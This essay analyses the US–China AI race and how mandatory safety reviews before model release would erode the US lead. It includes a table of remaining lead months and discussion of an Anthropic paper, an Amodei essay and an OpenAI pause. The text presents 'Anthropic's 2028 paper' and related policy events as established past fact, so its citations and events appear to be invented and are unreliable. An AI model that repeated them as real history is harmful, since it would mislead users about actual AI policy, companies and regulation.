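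Anthropic's *2028* paper makes a similar case more cautiously. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened the chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. It also argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments afraid to regulate. A long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules, though the paper does not say that American developers should use that room to slow down.

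Amodei does not say so either in his June essay, though his proposal would require developers to do more before release. He wants outside testers to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He separately calls for tighter chip controls, but does not estimate how much of the lead the testing would use up.

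Not everyone believes that the US can secure a lead of one to two years. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its views on China as articles of faith and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to cut off. Its forecast of the US lead depends on the claim that these developers have stayed close mainly by getting round the chip controls and copying American models. If their own engineering explains more of their progress than Anthropic thinks, closing the loopholes would gain the US less time.

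How much a safety review shortens a lead depends mostly on what has to stop during the review. Suppose the US is seven months ahead and Congress requires a one-month review of every new generation of models. The table shows how many months of the lead would remain.

| Generations reviewed | Review delays the release only | Review also halts research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
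| 7 | 6 | 0 |

When a review delays only the release, developers keep working on the next model. Every model comes out a month late, but the delays do not accumulate, so the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. The lead in internal models does not shrink. If research also has to stop during the review, the delay grows by a month with each generation.

The calculations assume that Chinese developers' pace doesn't depend on American releases. If they learn a lot from American models, a late American release would delay them too, and the US would lose less than the table indicates. But if AI is speeding up research, each month brings more progress than the last. A one-month halt would still set the US back a month, but the US would miss out on more progress than it would have in a one-month halt a year earlier.

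By the same reasoning, the 90-day review that Trump rejected in May would have reduced a seven-month lead in released models to about four months, and the 30-day version reduces it to six. Neither review period would have stopped a developer from working on its next model. The fear behind the May rejection was therefore reasonable as a concern about American companies' sales, but much less reasonable as a concern about which country would first build a model that could cripple the other's power grid.

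The size of the lead matters just as much. Amodei's six months would leave 18 months of a two-year lead but only one month of a seven-month lead. With the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, the US could halt research for a month in each of four generations and still be eight to 20 months ahead.

A review that delays only releases slows developers little, partly because it doesn't restrict the riskiest work. It could not have prevented OpenAI's July accident, which happened during testing. To prevent accidents like that, a law would sometimes have to stop work inside the company, though not necessarily for a month. By California's account, OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models lasted six days. Its American rivals carried on, so the national lead may not have changed. A law that made every American developer stop for those six days would have used up about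 a thirty-fifth of a seven-month lead.
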